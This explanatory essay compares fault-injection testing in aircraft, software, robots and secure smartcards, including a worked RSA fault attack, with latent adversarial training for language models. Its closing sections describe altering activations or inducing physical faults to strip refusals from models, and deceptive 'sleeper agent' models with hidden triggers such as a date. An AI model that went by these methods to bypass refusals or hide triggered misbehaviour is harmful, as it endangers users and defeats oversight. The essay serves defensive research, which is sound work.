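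In 2011, aircraft certification had no specific requirements for single-event effects. An international technical specification had existed since 2006, and the FAA, the American regulator, was considering it for future guidance. EASA, the European regulator, had asked applicants in recent certifications, including those of the Airbus A380 and A350, to consider single and multiple upsets.

A manufacturer can assess upsets without injecting any. Northrop Grumman later calculated that the LTN-101 would suffer one upset in about 51,000 hours, and that the unit's self-tests would detect all the relevant failures. But the calculation covered only single upsets in working memory, and the company checked their effects against its existing list of failure modes. By then, two LTN-101 units, one of them twice, had failed in flight in a way that wasn't on the list.

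### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising between Singapore and Perth when one of its three LTN-101 units began sending intermittent wrong values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 seriously.

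The harmful spikes were in the readings for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers lower the nose when the reading is high. The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors. For most measurements, the computers used the median of three values, which ignores a single wrong one. For angle of attack, they used the average of the first two, because of aerodynamic effects at the sensors' locations, and compared all three to catch bad readings. If the first or second disagreed with the others, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted whatever value came next.

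Here is a simplified version of the sequence, with the healthy readings set at 2°:

| Time since first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (average) |
| 0 s | spike | 2° | 2° | 2° (remembered) |
| 0.6 s | 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° (remembered) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2° | 2° | 26° (average) |

At 26°, the computers commanded 10° of nose-down elevator, close to the most these protections could demand.

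The ATSB concluded that many of the spikes arose when the unit's processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. Each measurement leaves the unit as a 32-bit word with a parity bit that helps the receiver detect transmission errors. But the unit ran its range checks before the mix-up and calculated the parity bit after it, so the bit was valid for the mislabelled word. The manufacturer had estimated that the self-tests would detect 93.5% of the unit's failures, but none of the tests could detect this failure in the air data. The speed limiter's check misses an entry of 258 for the same reason.

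The ATSB never established what triggered the failure. It judged software bugs, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and found too little evidence to estimate the likelihood of a particle strike. The processor's memory had no error correction, which made a strike more plausible. But only three cases of this failure were known in 128 million hours of operation, and two were in the same unit. That would be a strange coincidence if random particle strikes were the cause, unless that unit was unusually sensitive to them.

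The 2005 beam test had produced no spikes, but it included only one run on this version of the processor module, with neutrons near the low end of the high-energy range. An expert advised testing the affected units in a beam with a broad range of energies. The two manufacturers thought this wasn't worthwhile, partly because more common failures might hide the one they were looking for. So it is unknown whether a better beam test would have revealed the fault in the LTN-101.

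A tester could have exposed the weakness in the flight computer in seconds by injecting two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. After the accident, Airbus confirmed in simulations that spikes of the recorded size could cause the elevator movements. Airbus could also have injected such spikes when it developed the system in the early 1990s, because one of its simulators let engineers inject values for several hundred inputs and watch the effects.

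Airbus had no reason to try that pattern. Its engineers knew that spikes occurred, but in their experience a flight had very few or none. They had added the 1.2-second delay only after a test flight in December 1991, when an earlier version of the software rejected a correct sensor because two others were wrong. Their safety assessment of the new version found only one way a false nose-down command could occur, which was for two units to send wrong data at the same time, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. On the Qantas flight, a single unit caused the command. This was the only known case in the 28 million hours that A330s and A340s had flown by the end of 2009. The calculation had left out this scenario, though one event is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

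Airbus told the ATSB that nobody could test every combination of inputs to such a system. The ATSB agreed that a test programme wouldn't realistically have included this pair of spikes unless someone already suspected a problem. But it thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining how the algorithm handled all types of input in each mode, especially when it switched between modes.

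A cruder test might have worked too. In 2006, the same failure sent spikes to the flight computers for 30 minutes with no reported effect on the flight path, and in 2008 it caused two pitch-downs in five minutes. Judging by those flights, a tester who fed random spikes into the computer for a few days would probably have seen the nose go down. But this would have meant injecting far more spikes than anyone believed a real unit could send, so an engineer who injects only realistic faults would have had no reason to do it. Limiting tests to physically possible faults can exclude real ones when engineers are wrong about what is possible.

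### The A320 fix of 2025

A more recent case involved a newer version of a flight computer. On 30 October 2025, an A320 descended without a command for several seconds before the autopilot corrected the descent. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* identifies the aircraft as a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark. Airbus found that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls need, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*.

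On 28 November, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected elevator aileron computers before the next flight. These computers control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airlines could still make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The FAA (2026) issued a matching emergency order the same day. Airlines had to change the computers from version L104 to L103+. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, newer aircraft needed only a software change, which took a few hours at most and essentially reversed a recent update, while older ones reportedly needed new hardware.

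EASA replaced its order in July 2026 and now also accepts later versions of the computer that Airbus has approved. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor, based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. The directive doesn't mention radiation. Its worst case is an elevator movement that could overload the aircraft's structure, which is more severe than anything that happened on the Qantas flight.

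Where a software change was enough to fix the problem, the chips stayed the same, so particles presumably flip their bits as often as before. If Airbus is right about radiation, this suggests that the earlier update had left $\sigma$ in the formula above unchanged but raised $p$, the share of flips that do harm. A beam test could have revealed this only if someone had run it on the whole computer, rather than the chips alone, and repeated it after the update.

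The cheaper test would have been to inject the same simulated bit flips into the old and new versions before release and compare the results. The number of flips needed depends on which data were exposed, which EASA's directive doesn't identify. If the update had left an important variable without an error check, a small number of injections aimed at such variables would probably have found it. But even a large number could have missed a flip that did harm only at one moment in the program's cycle.

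## Corrupting program data at will to stand in for unknown bugs

Airbus could have exposed the flaw in the A330's flight computer by injecting more spikes than its engineers thought a real unit could send. In the 1990s, Jeffrey Voas and his colleagues at the American company Reliable Software Technologies made a general method of going beyond realistic faults in this way. They were interested in programming mistakes, which are even harder to model realistically because an engineer can't list the bugs she hasn't found, as she can the ways a wire fails. Standards from NASA and Underwriters Laboratories name broad classes of mistakes, such as endless loops and events in the wrong order, but don't specify which bugs to inject.

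Voas, McGraw and colleagues, in *A "Crystal Ball" for Software Liability*, argue that the tester doesn't need such a list. A bug can do harm only by corrupting the program's state as it runs, so that a variable gets a wrong value or the program takes a wrong branch. A broken sensor, a damaged file and a mistyped entry do harm in the same way. The tester can therefore ignore the cause, write a wrong value into the program and see what happens.

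The argument for corrupting program data to stand in for unknown bugs is the closest in engineering to the case for attacking activations. Latent adversarial training rests on roughly the same reasoning, with an unknown prompt in place of the unknown bug and an activation in place of the variable.

### From hidden bugs to harmful outputs

Voas started with a different problem, which was how bugs escape testing. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, estimates three probabilities for each section of a program. PIE stands for propagation, infection and execution, but the steps are easier to follow in reverse:

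- Execution is the chance that the program runs the section at all. The tester feeds in typical inputs and counts.
- Infection is the chance that a mistake in the section would make the data wrong. The tester plants small mistakes in the code and counts how often a stored value changes.
- Propagation is the chance that wrong data would change the output. The tester overwrites the stored value and counts how often the output differs.

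Suppose the speed limiter should round the wheel sensor's reading down, but a programmer made it round to the nearest whole number. The program runs that line on every pass, so the execution probability is 1. About half of the readings come out 1 km/h too high, so the infection probability is 0.5. An extra 1 km/h affects the throttle only when the car is travelling right at the limit, perhaps on one pass in 100. The chance that a random pass reveals the mistake is then

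$$1 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$$

A tester would need to check about 600 randomly chosen passes to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

For this purpose, a low propagation probability is bad because it means bugs can hide. Voas later used the same experiment to look for danger, where a low probability is good because it means the program absorbs errors. *Extended Propagation Analysis*, a summary of the later version, lists what the tester must supply: typical inputs, the places to inject, and a definition of unacceptable outputs. The tester now counts only the runs that end in an unacceptable output and ignores other changes.

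Defining the harm in advance also avoids a problem with golden runs. Testers who compare runs this way usually treat any deviation from the golden run as a sign that the error has spread (Winter et al., 2023). But if the program always varies from run to run, some of those deviations are unrelated to the injected error.

The results can also guide repairs. *Building software recovery assertions from a fault injection-based propagation analysis* (Voas, 1997) uses them to build checks that stop a component from releasing undesirable outputs. Voas calls a component failure-tolerant if its outputs stay desirable regardless of the programmer's mistakes.

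### A thousand corrupted limits

To apply the method to the speed limiter, the tester first defines the hazard as the throttle closing while the car is below the limit the driver chose. She sets a limit of 130 km/h, holds the speed at 100 km/h with the pedal pressed, and overwrites the limit with a random value from 0 to 255 immediately after the program stores it. She does this 1,000 times. Of the 256 possible values, the 100 below the car's speed close the throttle, so she should count about 390 hazardous runs, or 39%.

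That percentage depends heavily on how she chose the wrong values and how fast the car was going:

| Source of the wrong limit | Hazardous at 100 km/h | Hazardous at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Random value from 0 to 255 | 39% | 20% |
| One random bit flipped | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Random error of up to 10 km/h | 0% | 0% |
| Driver's entry of 258 stored as 2 | 100% | 100% |

The 39% is an estimate of how often the limiter does harm once its limit is wrong, assuming that all wrong values are equally likely and the car is travelling at 100. It is the $p$ in the formula for aircraft computers, but the rest of that formula has no counterpart for unknown bugs.

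Voas and McGraw's group acknowledged this limit, using the example of a program that reads a sensor. If a tester corrupts the sensor's signal, the fraction of outputs that are bad is a relative measure of risk. An absolute measure also requires knowing how often the sensor fails and how closely the injected values resemble its real failures. For a worst-case estimate, Voas and colleagues suggest multiplying the largest fraction found for any class of error by how often that class occurs.

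This is not a true worst case, because the fraction is an average over the injected values, and a single bug doesn't behave like a random draw from all possible wrong values. If the limit goes wrong once in 10,000 hours, the 39% implies a hazard about once in 26,000 hours. But if the cause is always an entry of 258, every occurrence is hazardous and the hazard rate is once in 10,000 hours.

The experiment is still a very good way to find the weakness. The tester learns that the limiter applies any limit it is given, even if she never thought of 258. She would learn this even if the program kept an inverted second copy of the limit, because she corrupts the limit before the program copies it.

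Where to inject matters as much as what value to inject, and Voas chose only the value at random. The tester corrupts the variable that the latest statement assigned or, if that statement made a decision, forces the program down a different branch. Each injection therefore simulates the failure of one particular calculation. If the result is bad, the tester knows which line to inspect, whereas someone who adds a vector to a language model's activations has no such line.

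### Train control, and errors that could never happen

The group's main example of success is the Advanced Automated Train Control system, built by Hughes. The testers corrupted its data at random, without a list of likely failures. Hughes then corrected the code in places that no other safety method had flagged. Voas and colleagues report similar success with a medical application. *Predicting how badly "good" software can behave* (Voas, Charron and colleagues, 1997) describes four case studies that combined fault injection with extremely rare inputs.

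These reports are good evidence that random corruption can reveal things worth fixing, but weaker evidence that it prevents accidents. Voas's company developed its own fault-injection tool, and the group says it can't tell how much the repairs to the train controller reduced the problems it would have had in service.

Some of the injected errors could never occur on their own. Voas and colleagues divide the possible corruptions of a program's state into those that its own bugs can cause, those that outside failures can cause, and those that neither can cause. They say the last group doesn't matter for liability. But random injection can produce all three kinds, and the tester usually doesn't know which kind she has injected.

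They argue that this may not matter much. They cite research suggesting that different wrong values at the same point in a program tend to have similar effects, probably because the program then follows similar paths. If so, injecting an impossible value can show what a possible one would do. They admit that they don't yet have results confirming this for their purposes, and later experiments on error propagation did not find this uniformity. The limiter is a small counterexample, since a limit of 131 is harmless but a limit of 2 is not.

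Mutation testers rely on the coupling hypothesis, the idea that tests which catch simple artificial bugs will also catch most complicated real ones. Winter et al. note that software fault injection has no established equivalent. Without one, a harmful result shows that a certain kind of corruption is dangerous, but not whether any real bug would cause that corruption.

### Bad values sent between programs

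Testers can avoid part of this problem by corrupting only what one piece of software sends to another. In Carnegie Mellon University's Ballista project, testers called operating system functions with invalid arguments, such as a null pointer where the function needed a memory address. They drew these from a small dictionary of troublesome values collected over years of experiments. They also included ordinary values, because a function that rejects its first argument may never check the second.

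An invalid argument is easier to justify as a test than a corrupted internal variable, because any program on the computer could send it, by mistake or on purpose. Testing with invalid arguments also doesn't require the source code, but it can only produce internal states that some call can reach.

*Comparing operating systems using robustness benchmarks* (Koopman, Sung and colleagues, 1997) graded the results on the CRASH scale (catastrophic, restart, abort, silent and hindering). In a catastrophic failure the whole system goes down, while in a silent one the call fails without reporting an error. Ballista covered 30 systems in total, most of which mishandled more than 10% of the tests. The testers found 57 functions that could crash the entire operating system with a single bad call.

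Researchers at the same university later adapted the approach to robots. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) describes five years of tests on 17 systems, including ground vehicles, a robot arm and software for an autonomous helicopter. The team found hundreds of bugs and analysed more than 150 of them, from the 11 projects whose results they were allowed to discuss.

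A robot's components constantly exchange messages, such as the current speed or a map of the surroundings. The testers intercepted these messages on a running robot or simulation and changed selected fields, for instance setting the speed to an exceptional value for a chosen period. The altered message is an input to the component that receives it, but a corrupted internal state of the robot as a whole.

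They left the other messages alone because a robot needs constant feedback to keep operating. Of the 133 bugs they could classify this way, 74 appeared only if the robot had received suitable messages beforehand, continued to receive them afterwards, or both. One vehicle's speed limit failed only in reverse, because the program didn't remove the minus sign before comparing the speed with the limit.

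Another robot failed on NaN ("not a number"), a value programs use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so when the measured speed was NaN, the robot never detected that it had exceeded the limit and kept accelerating. A speed limiter that stored its speed in a format allowing NaN would have the same defect, because `speed > limit` would be false and the pedal would still control the throttle.

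This robot did not crash, so a tester who looked only for crashes would have missed the problem. About 69% of the bugs in the study caused a crash or a hang, but many of the robots had no written safety requirements to test against. For one robot that had them, 64% of the bugs violated those requirements without causing a crash or a hang. The difference suggests that testers find more silent failures when they have written safety requirements.

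The testers could trigger 42% of the bugs by sending one wrong value in one field, once. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that these bugs lie close to normal operation and are therefore likely to occur in service. But they measure closeness by the number of fields a tester has to change, and a single field set to NaN may still be very rare in service. Many bugs required particular values in 10 to 14 fields, and ordinary traffic happened to supply most of those values. A tester who made up whole messages at random would almost never have hit the right combination.

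### Scores and repairs

People can use results like Ballista's to rank systems. An operating system that mishandles 10% of the tests looks twice as robust as one that mishandles 20%. In 2002 Philip Koopman, who worked on both Ballista and the robot tests, criticised fault injection as a benchmark. He also co-chaired the *Workshop on Dependability Benchmarking* (2002) at DSN, an international conference on dependable systems. Its organisers wanted practical ways to compare systems but noted that dependability is much harder to measure than speed, partly because different applications need different things from it.

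Two versions of the limiter show how badly a ranking can go wrong. Limiter A rejects any limit below 30 km/h. Limiter B has no such check but keeps an inverted second copy. At 100 km/h, a tester who overwrites the limit with random values gets these results:

| | Limiter A | Limiter B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted before the copy is made | 27% hazardous | 39% hazardous |
| One copy corrupted afterwards | 27% hazardous | 0% hazardous |

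Limiter A does better in the first test and limiter B does better in the second. If the wrong values are random, B is safer overall when fewer than 70% of real corruptions happen before the copying. Nobody knows that percentage for undiscovered bugs, so the tester can't say which limiter is better, however many runs she does.

Better tools solve only part of this problem. Giuffrida, Kuijsten and Tanenbaum (2013) complain that existing tools inject faults at fixed memory locations or at random, which makes experiments hard to reproduce or compare across systems. Their tool injects realistic software faults in a controlled way as the program runs. This helps two laboratories get the same score for limiter A, but to rank A against B they would still need to know how common each kind of corruption is.

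Koopman objects to scores but not to testing protections. In *Fail Safe Mechanisms Must Be Tested* (2014), he tells engineers to test every fail-safe mechanism, by deliberate fault injection if necessary, for much the same reason that car makers do. His example is a watchdog timer, a circuit that resets a computer when its program hangs. Somebody may have forgotten to switch it on.

Voas's method is also still useful despite the criticism, as long as the tester is looking for weaknesses rather than a score. Voas and colleagues treat even one undesirable output as a sign that the code may not be robust enough. The developers of the accelerating robot could add a check for NaN without knowing how often its speed sensor would produce one. If the injections do no harm, the tester can conclude much less, as with any passed fault-injection test.

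The argument for fixing a weakness however rare it is assumes that the repair is easy. Most repairs in the robot study were easy. Simple filters on incoming values would have prevented 58 of the bugs, checks that values agree with one another would have prevented 40, and only 14 could not have been prevented by either. When a repair would take a lot of work, developers need some idea of how often the problem will occur before they decide whether to make it. They also have to weigh the risk that the new code will introduce new bugs.

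## Faults chosen by an attacker, as secure chips are evaluated

Voas could measure how much harm a corrupted variable would do, but not how often an unknown bug would corrupt it. Evaluators of secure chips don't need to know that frequency, because they assume that somebody will cause the fault on purpose. A bank card holds a secret key, and a thief can keep the card on a workbench for months while trying to make its chip malfunction. The thief might need only an afternoon to cause a fault that would occur naturally once in a million years. Evaluators therefore ask how much skill, time and equipment an attacker would need to cause the fault. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the American standard also known as FIPS 140-3, likewise gives designers the goal of making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it.

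A protection that works against accidents can fail against an attacker. The speed limiter's inverted second copy protects well against radiation, because two particles would have to flip matching bits at nearly the same time. But if a driver wants to remove the limit his delivery company set, and he can write to the memory, he can change both copies and the check will pass. Double failures were rare in the FTMP calculation because two independent failures had to coincide, but an attacker's two faults aren't independent.

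### One wrong signature

*On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) showed that a single wrong answer can reveal a chip's secret key. Its best-known case is RSA, a common method for signing digital messages. The chip's secret is a pair of large primes, $p$ and $q$. Their product $n$ is public, and so is a number $e$ that lets anyone check a signature $s$ by dividing $s^e$ by $n$. The remainder should be the message $m$. The secret is safe because nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to work out $p$ and $q$ from a large enough $n$.

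To save time, many chips calculate the signature in two halves, one using $p$ and one using $q$, and then combine them. Suppose a fault corrupts only the half that uses $q$. The chip returns a wrong signature $s'$, for which $s'^e - m$ is still a multiple of $p$ but no longer a multiple of $q$. The largest number that divides both this difference and $n$ is therefore $p$:

$$\gcd(s'^e - m,\; n) = p$$

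A computer can find this common divisor almost instantly, even for huge numbers. Dividing $n$ by $p$ gives $q$, and the attacker can then sign anything the chip could.

With tiny numbers, let $p = 5$, $q = 11$, $n = 55$, $e = 3$ and $m = 2$. The correct signature is 18, because $18^3 = 5832$, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If a fault flips one bit in the half that uses $q$, turning a 7 into a 6, the chip returns 28 instead. Then $28^3 - 2 = 21950$, which 5 divides and 11 does not, so the attacker has found $p$. (This short version of the attack comes from a 1996 memo by Arjen Lenstra.)

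The attacker chooses little more than when the fault occurs. Almost any error will do if it affects only one of the halves, so the attacker doesn't need to hit a particular bit. Boneh and colleagues assumed random hardware faults.

Other cryptographic schemes take more faults to break. *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), the journal version, estimates that an attacker would need about 10 faulty runs to break one scheme for proving identity and about 10,000 to break another. Breaking the second scheme would take about 10,000 years if faults occurred naturally once a year, but under three hours if an attacker could cause one every second.

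As a defence, the chip can check each signature before releasing it, but the attacker can then induce a fault in the check too. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, includes skipped instructions and inverted tests among the effects of deliberate faults. An evaluator therefore has to consider how hard it would be to defeat the calculation and the check together.

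### What an attack costs, in points

Somebody with unlimited time and money could probably break most chips, so evaluators need more than a pass or a fail. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, a secure product is one that resists attackers with a stated *attack potential*, as a lecture from TU Graz (2024) explains. For smartcards, European laboratories work out this potential with ENISA's points table, which has six factors:

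- Elapsed time, from less than an hour to more than four months.
- Expertise, from layman to experts in several fields.
- Knowledge of the product, from public information to designs that only a few people at the developer can see.
- Access, which mostly means the number of chips the attacker needs.
- Equipment, which is usually standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that.
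- Open samples, which are special chips with some of their protections switched off.

The laboratory scores an attack twice and adds the results. *Identification* covers developing the attack and showing that it works. *Exploitation* covers repeating it on another chip, and ENISA assumes that a different attacker does this using written instructions from the first. The general Common Criteria method combines the two phases. The smartcard industry separates them because an attack that took experts months to develop may be easy to repeat once somebody publishes a script.

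Two invented attacks on a bank card show how the scoring works. In the power attack, a hobbyist spends three weeks learning to disturb the card's power supply so that the chip skips its PIN check. In the laser attack, a team of experts spends three months and ruins 50 cards learning to corrupt a signature and disable the check on it.

| Factor | Power attack, identification | Power attack, exploitation | Laser attack, identification | Laser attack, exploitation |
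|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 (three weeks) | 3 (a few hours) | 5 (three months) | 4 (three days) |
| Expertise | 2 (proficient) | 2 (proficient) | 5 (expert) | 2 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the card | 0 (public) | 0 | 2 (restricted) | 0 |
| Cards needed | 0 (five) | 0 (one) | 2 (50) | 0 (one) |
| Equipment | 1 (standard) | 2 (standard) | 3 (specialised) | 4 (specialised) |
| Open samples | 0 | not allowed | 0 | not allowed |
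| Total | 6 | 7 | 17 | 10 |

The power attack scores 13 and the laser attack 27. The laboratory compares these totals with the following ranges, which GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips, still listed in May 2026:

| Total | The card resists attackers whose potential is |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | no rating |
| 16–20 | basic |
| 21–24 | enhanced-basic |
| 25–30 | moderate |
| 31 or more | high |

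If the power attack works, the card gets no rating, however well it resists lasers. If the developer fixes that weakness and the laser attack becomes the easiest, the card resists attackers of moderate potential but not those of high potential.

If every card of this type used the same signing key, nobody would need to attack another card once the laser team had extracted the key. ENISA generally gives no exploitation points in such a case, so the total would fall from 27 to 17 and the rating from moderate to basic, although the laboratory work would be just as hard.

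The chance that a fault does harm matters less here than in a car or an aircraft. If only one fault in 100 does harm, the accident rate in a car is a hundred times lower than if every fault did. An attacker with the same odds needs about 100 attempts, and ENISA notes that such an attack can still be useful. The low success rate protects the card much better if the chip permanently disables itself when it detects an attack, because the attacker may then lose a card with each failed attempt.

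### A level is not a rate

A resistance level isn't enough to predict how many cards thieves will break next year, because that also depends on how many people try, what they expect to gain and which other targets are easier. An engineer therefore can't calculate failures per billion hours from a rating of "moderate".

The level can also change while the chip stays the same, because expensive tools get cheaper and somebody may publish instructions that save the next attacker months of work. Publication doesn't affect the rate at which neutrons flip a chip's bits.

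The score also depends on judgment, unlike a measured failure rate. Industry experts chose the points, the developer can challenge the laboratory's scoring, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. The laboratory also scores only attacks it has thought of. ENISA suggests about three person-months for testing a new chip from scratch, so a high rating means that competent people found no easier attack in that time. The rating still helps a bank choose between two cards, since both have faced the same kind of attacker.

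### Required protections

The standards for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that encrypt data, sign it and store keys, focus more on which protections a product has. FIPS 140-3 defines four security levels. At level 3, a physical module needs either environmental failure protection or environmental failure testing, according to atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020). A module with failure protection detects abnormal temperatures or voltages and shuts down or erases its keys. In the testing option, the laboratory takes the module outside its normal operating range and checks that it stays secure. Level 4 requires both environmental failure protection and protection against induced faults.

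FIPS 140-3 follows the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The edition that replaced it, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), still has clauses on environmental protection and environmental testing. Both NIST and ISO/IEC warn that a module can conform to their standard without being secure.

When the limiter detects a fault, its safe state is to return control to the driver, because a car that won't accelerate is dangerous. A cryptographic module can instead erase its keys and become useless, because its owner would rather lose the service than let an attacker learn the secret.

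NIST also allows a tester to induce an error using a modified version of the module, as long as the code or circuitry responsible for the response under test is unchanged. A tester of the speed limiter could likewise use a debugger to overwrite one copy of the limit, but could not rewrite the comparison that is supposed to detect the change.

### Chips that only testers can get

Smartcard evaluators often have better access than a real attacker would. On an open sample, they can run their own test programs and switch off some countermeasures, which lets them find weak spots without destroying a card at every attempt. The developer may also supply samples with known secrets, so an evaluator who recovers part of a key can check it immediately and estimate how long recovering the rest would take.

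This access saves months of work, but it makes the result harder to interpret. TU Graz asks its students whether a device is still secure if an attack with full inside knowledge succeeds. ENISA addresses this problem by requiring evaluators to calculate the score twice, once for what they did and once for an attacker without the special samples. The lower score normally counts.

Suppose the laboratory develops the laser attack on tightly controlled open samples, which add 5 points. Finishing in three weeks instead of three months and ruining fewer than 10 cards together remove 4 points. The total is then 28, compared with 27 for an attacker without the samples, so the rating stays at 27.

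The results can also differ widely. ENISA considers it impractical to develop an attack without open samples if doing so would ruin 5,000 cards. The laboratory must then not count the attack against the card, even though its evaluators carried it out, provided that open samples aren't publicly available and the developer formally states that no card in the field offers the same function.

Another rule covers what ENISA calls sibling products, which are similar chips with fewer protections. If one is on sale, an attacker could practise on it instead of an open sample, so the laboratory must adjust the points for the open sample to reflect how easily an attacker could get the sibling.

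### Open-weight and hosted models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and attach a hook to it, so a tester who alters its activations has no special access. The attack also needs only standard equipment, which by ENISA's definition includes even a high-end graphics card. If a proficient programmer took a few days to find a change to the activations that stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and then published a script that a layman could run in minutes, the attack would score 5 for identification and 2 for exploitation on the smartcard table. The table was not designed for language models, but a total of 7 is so far below 16 that the exact points hardly matter. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so an attack developed on one copy works on all of them, much as a key extracted from one card works on every card that shares it.

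Making such a model resist activation attacks would improve its rating only if no other attack were easier, because the rating depends on the easiest route to the harmful output. A person who has the weights can also retrain the model instead of attacking its activations.

Users of a hosted model send text to a company's servers and receive text back. Only the company, or someone who has broken into its systems, can attach a hook. A tester with access to the activations is therefore like an evaluator with an open sample, and ENISA's rule would require a second score for an attacker who has only the public interface. If no such attacker could carry out the attack, and the company stated that none of its services let customers alter activations, the tester's result wouldn't count against the model.

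It could still count in two situations. The first is if the weights leaked, because the company could no longer make that statement and the hosted model would have to meet the same standard as an open one. The second is if access to the activations helps the tester find a harmful prompt that then works for any user. Internal access would then be part of identification only, like an open sample, and the evaluator would have to estimate how hard it is to find the prompt without that access. An attacker might shorten the search by practising on a similar open-weight model, the equivalent of a sibling product.

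A model that runs on a robot or other device in the customer's possession is closer to a smartcard. In *FATCAT*, a November 2026 preprint, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues report that physically induced faults can remove refusals from small models on such devices. They point out that if the weights are open, anyone can run a copy that doesn't refuse, so the attack matters mainly when the weights are secret or the model controls what the device does.

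For all these models, a company could use a resistance level to judge which attackers it has to worry about, but the effort an attack takes is no guide to how often the model will misbehave for people who aren't attacking it. A smartcard evaluator can leave accidental faults to other tests, but the developer of a language model also has to worry about harmful behaviour that an ordinary prompt might trigger by accident.

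## Perturbing activations to stand in for inputs nobody has found

Some researchers train language models to withstand changes to their activations even though they don't expect anybody to make such changes. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) worry about harmful behaviour that the developers didn't foresee. They can't find the inputs that would trigger it, so they alter activations instead. They state that they aren't concerned about an attacker with access to the model's internals.

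The usual way to find bad inputs is adversarial training. An adversary (a person or a program) searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers then train the model to behave well on them. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes on the work of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, outlines his argument that this would be enough with unlimited computing power, because a developer could run the model on every possible situation and train away each catastrophe. In practice there are too many situations to test, so the adversary can only sample them.

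Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considers how much a clean sample is worth. In the simplest case, the model misbehaves at random with a fixed but unknown probability, and real use is just like training. If every probability seemed equally plausible at the start and the model has behaved well $n$ times, the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses is

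$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a model gives a million good answers in testing, the chance that the next million include a bad one is still about one half. A bad answer is fairly unlikely only if people use the model much less than the developer tested it.

### A trigger the tester cannot produce

Real use may also differ from training in ways that a model can detect. Hubinger's main worry is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training in order to pursue some other aim later. He takes an example from Christiano, who mentored him on this work at OpenAI. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes, and nobody had published its factors when Hubinger wrote. Suppose a model misbehaves only if its input contains them. Written as ordinary code, the relevant part would be:

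```
found = p > 1 and q > 1 and p * q == RSA_2048
if found:
    misbehave()
```

Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to supply a correct pair. Adversarial training would therefore never trigger the misbehaviour, and the model might do harm years later, when somebody published the factors. A tester with a debugger can set `found` to true without factoring anything and see what the program does.

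A trigger can also be easy to type but hard to guess. Hubinger suggests the date as one possibility, and he and others later built a model with such a trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this "sleeper agent" behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and that adversarial training could even strengthen the hidden behaviour.

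Christiano's relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input. Training penalises the model if it would misbehave on inputs that fit the description.

Christiano requires that the adversary can easily find a damning description if one exists, and that a good model can still pass. The second requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which assume the misbehaviour they are supposed to reveal.

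Hubinger would rather weight the descriptions than ban some of them. He multiplies the probability that the described situation arises in use by the probability that the model then misbehaves. This resembles the failure-rate calculation for aircraft computers, but somebody has to estimate both probabilities, including the probability of misbehavior on inputs that nobody can construct. Hubinger hoped that a more capable version of the model could make these estimates with human help and good tools for inspecting the model's internals.

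A tester who can change activations does not need the input or a description of it. According to the notes on his work, Christiano also suggested letting the adversary alter activations "in some reasonable way". Later research has largely been about which alterations should count as reasonable.

### Jermyn's Surgeon

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) turned the idea into a practical scheme with two parts. The Agent is the model in training. The Surgeon is an adversary that has access to the Agent's activations and can change them, for instance by adding 5 to one of them. The Surgeon searches for the changes that most increase the loss, a number that measures how bad the Agent's output is. The Agent then learns to behave well despite those changes.

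In the RSA-2048 example, the Surgeon only has to find the switch that the factors would flip. Jermyn compares the Surgeon's changes to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can make the Agent think about hurting people during a harmless conversation, and training should teach the Agent not to act on the thought.

The reasoning is close to Voas's for unknown bugs, since an unknown prompt can affect a model's answer only through the activations it produces. Jermyn pictures the Surgeon as "a fuzzer with access to program memory". A fuzzer feeds a program many random inputs, and one that can also write to the program's memory is a fault injector, though Jermyn doesn't use that term. He wants a tool this simple because a more sophisticated adversary might have aims of its own and train the Agent to share them.

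The scheme fails if the Surgeon can't find the switch. Jermyn accepts that a model could scramble its calculations so thoroughly that nobody can control its output by changing them. He thinks the method has to start before a model becomes good at deception.

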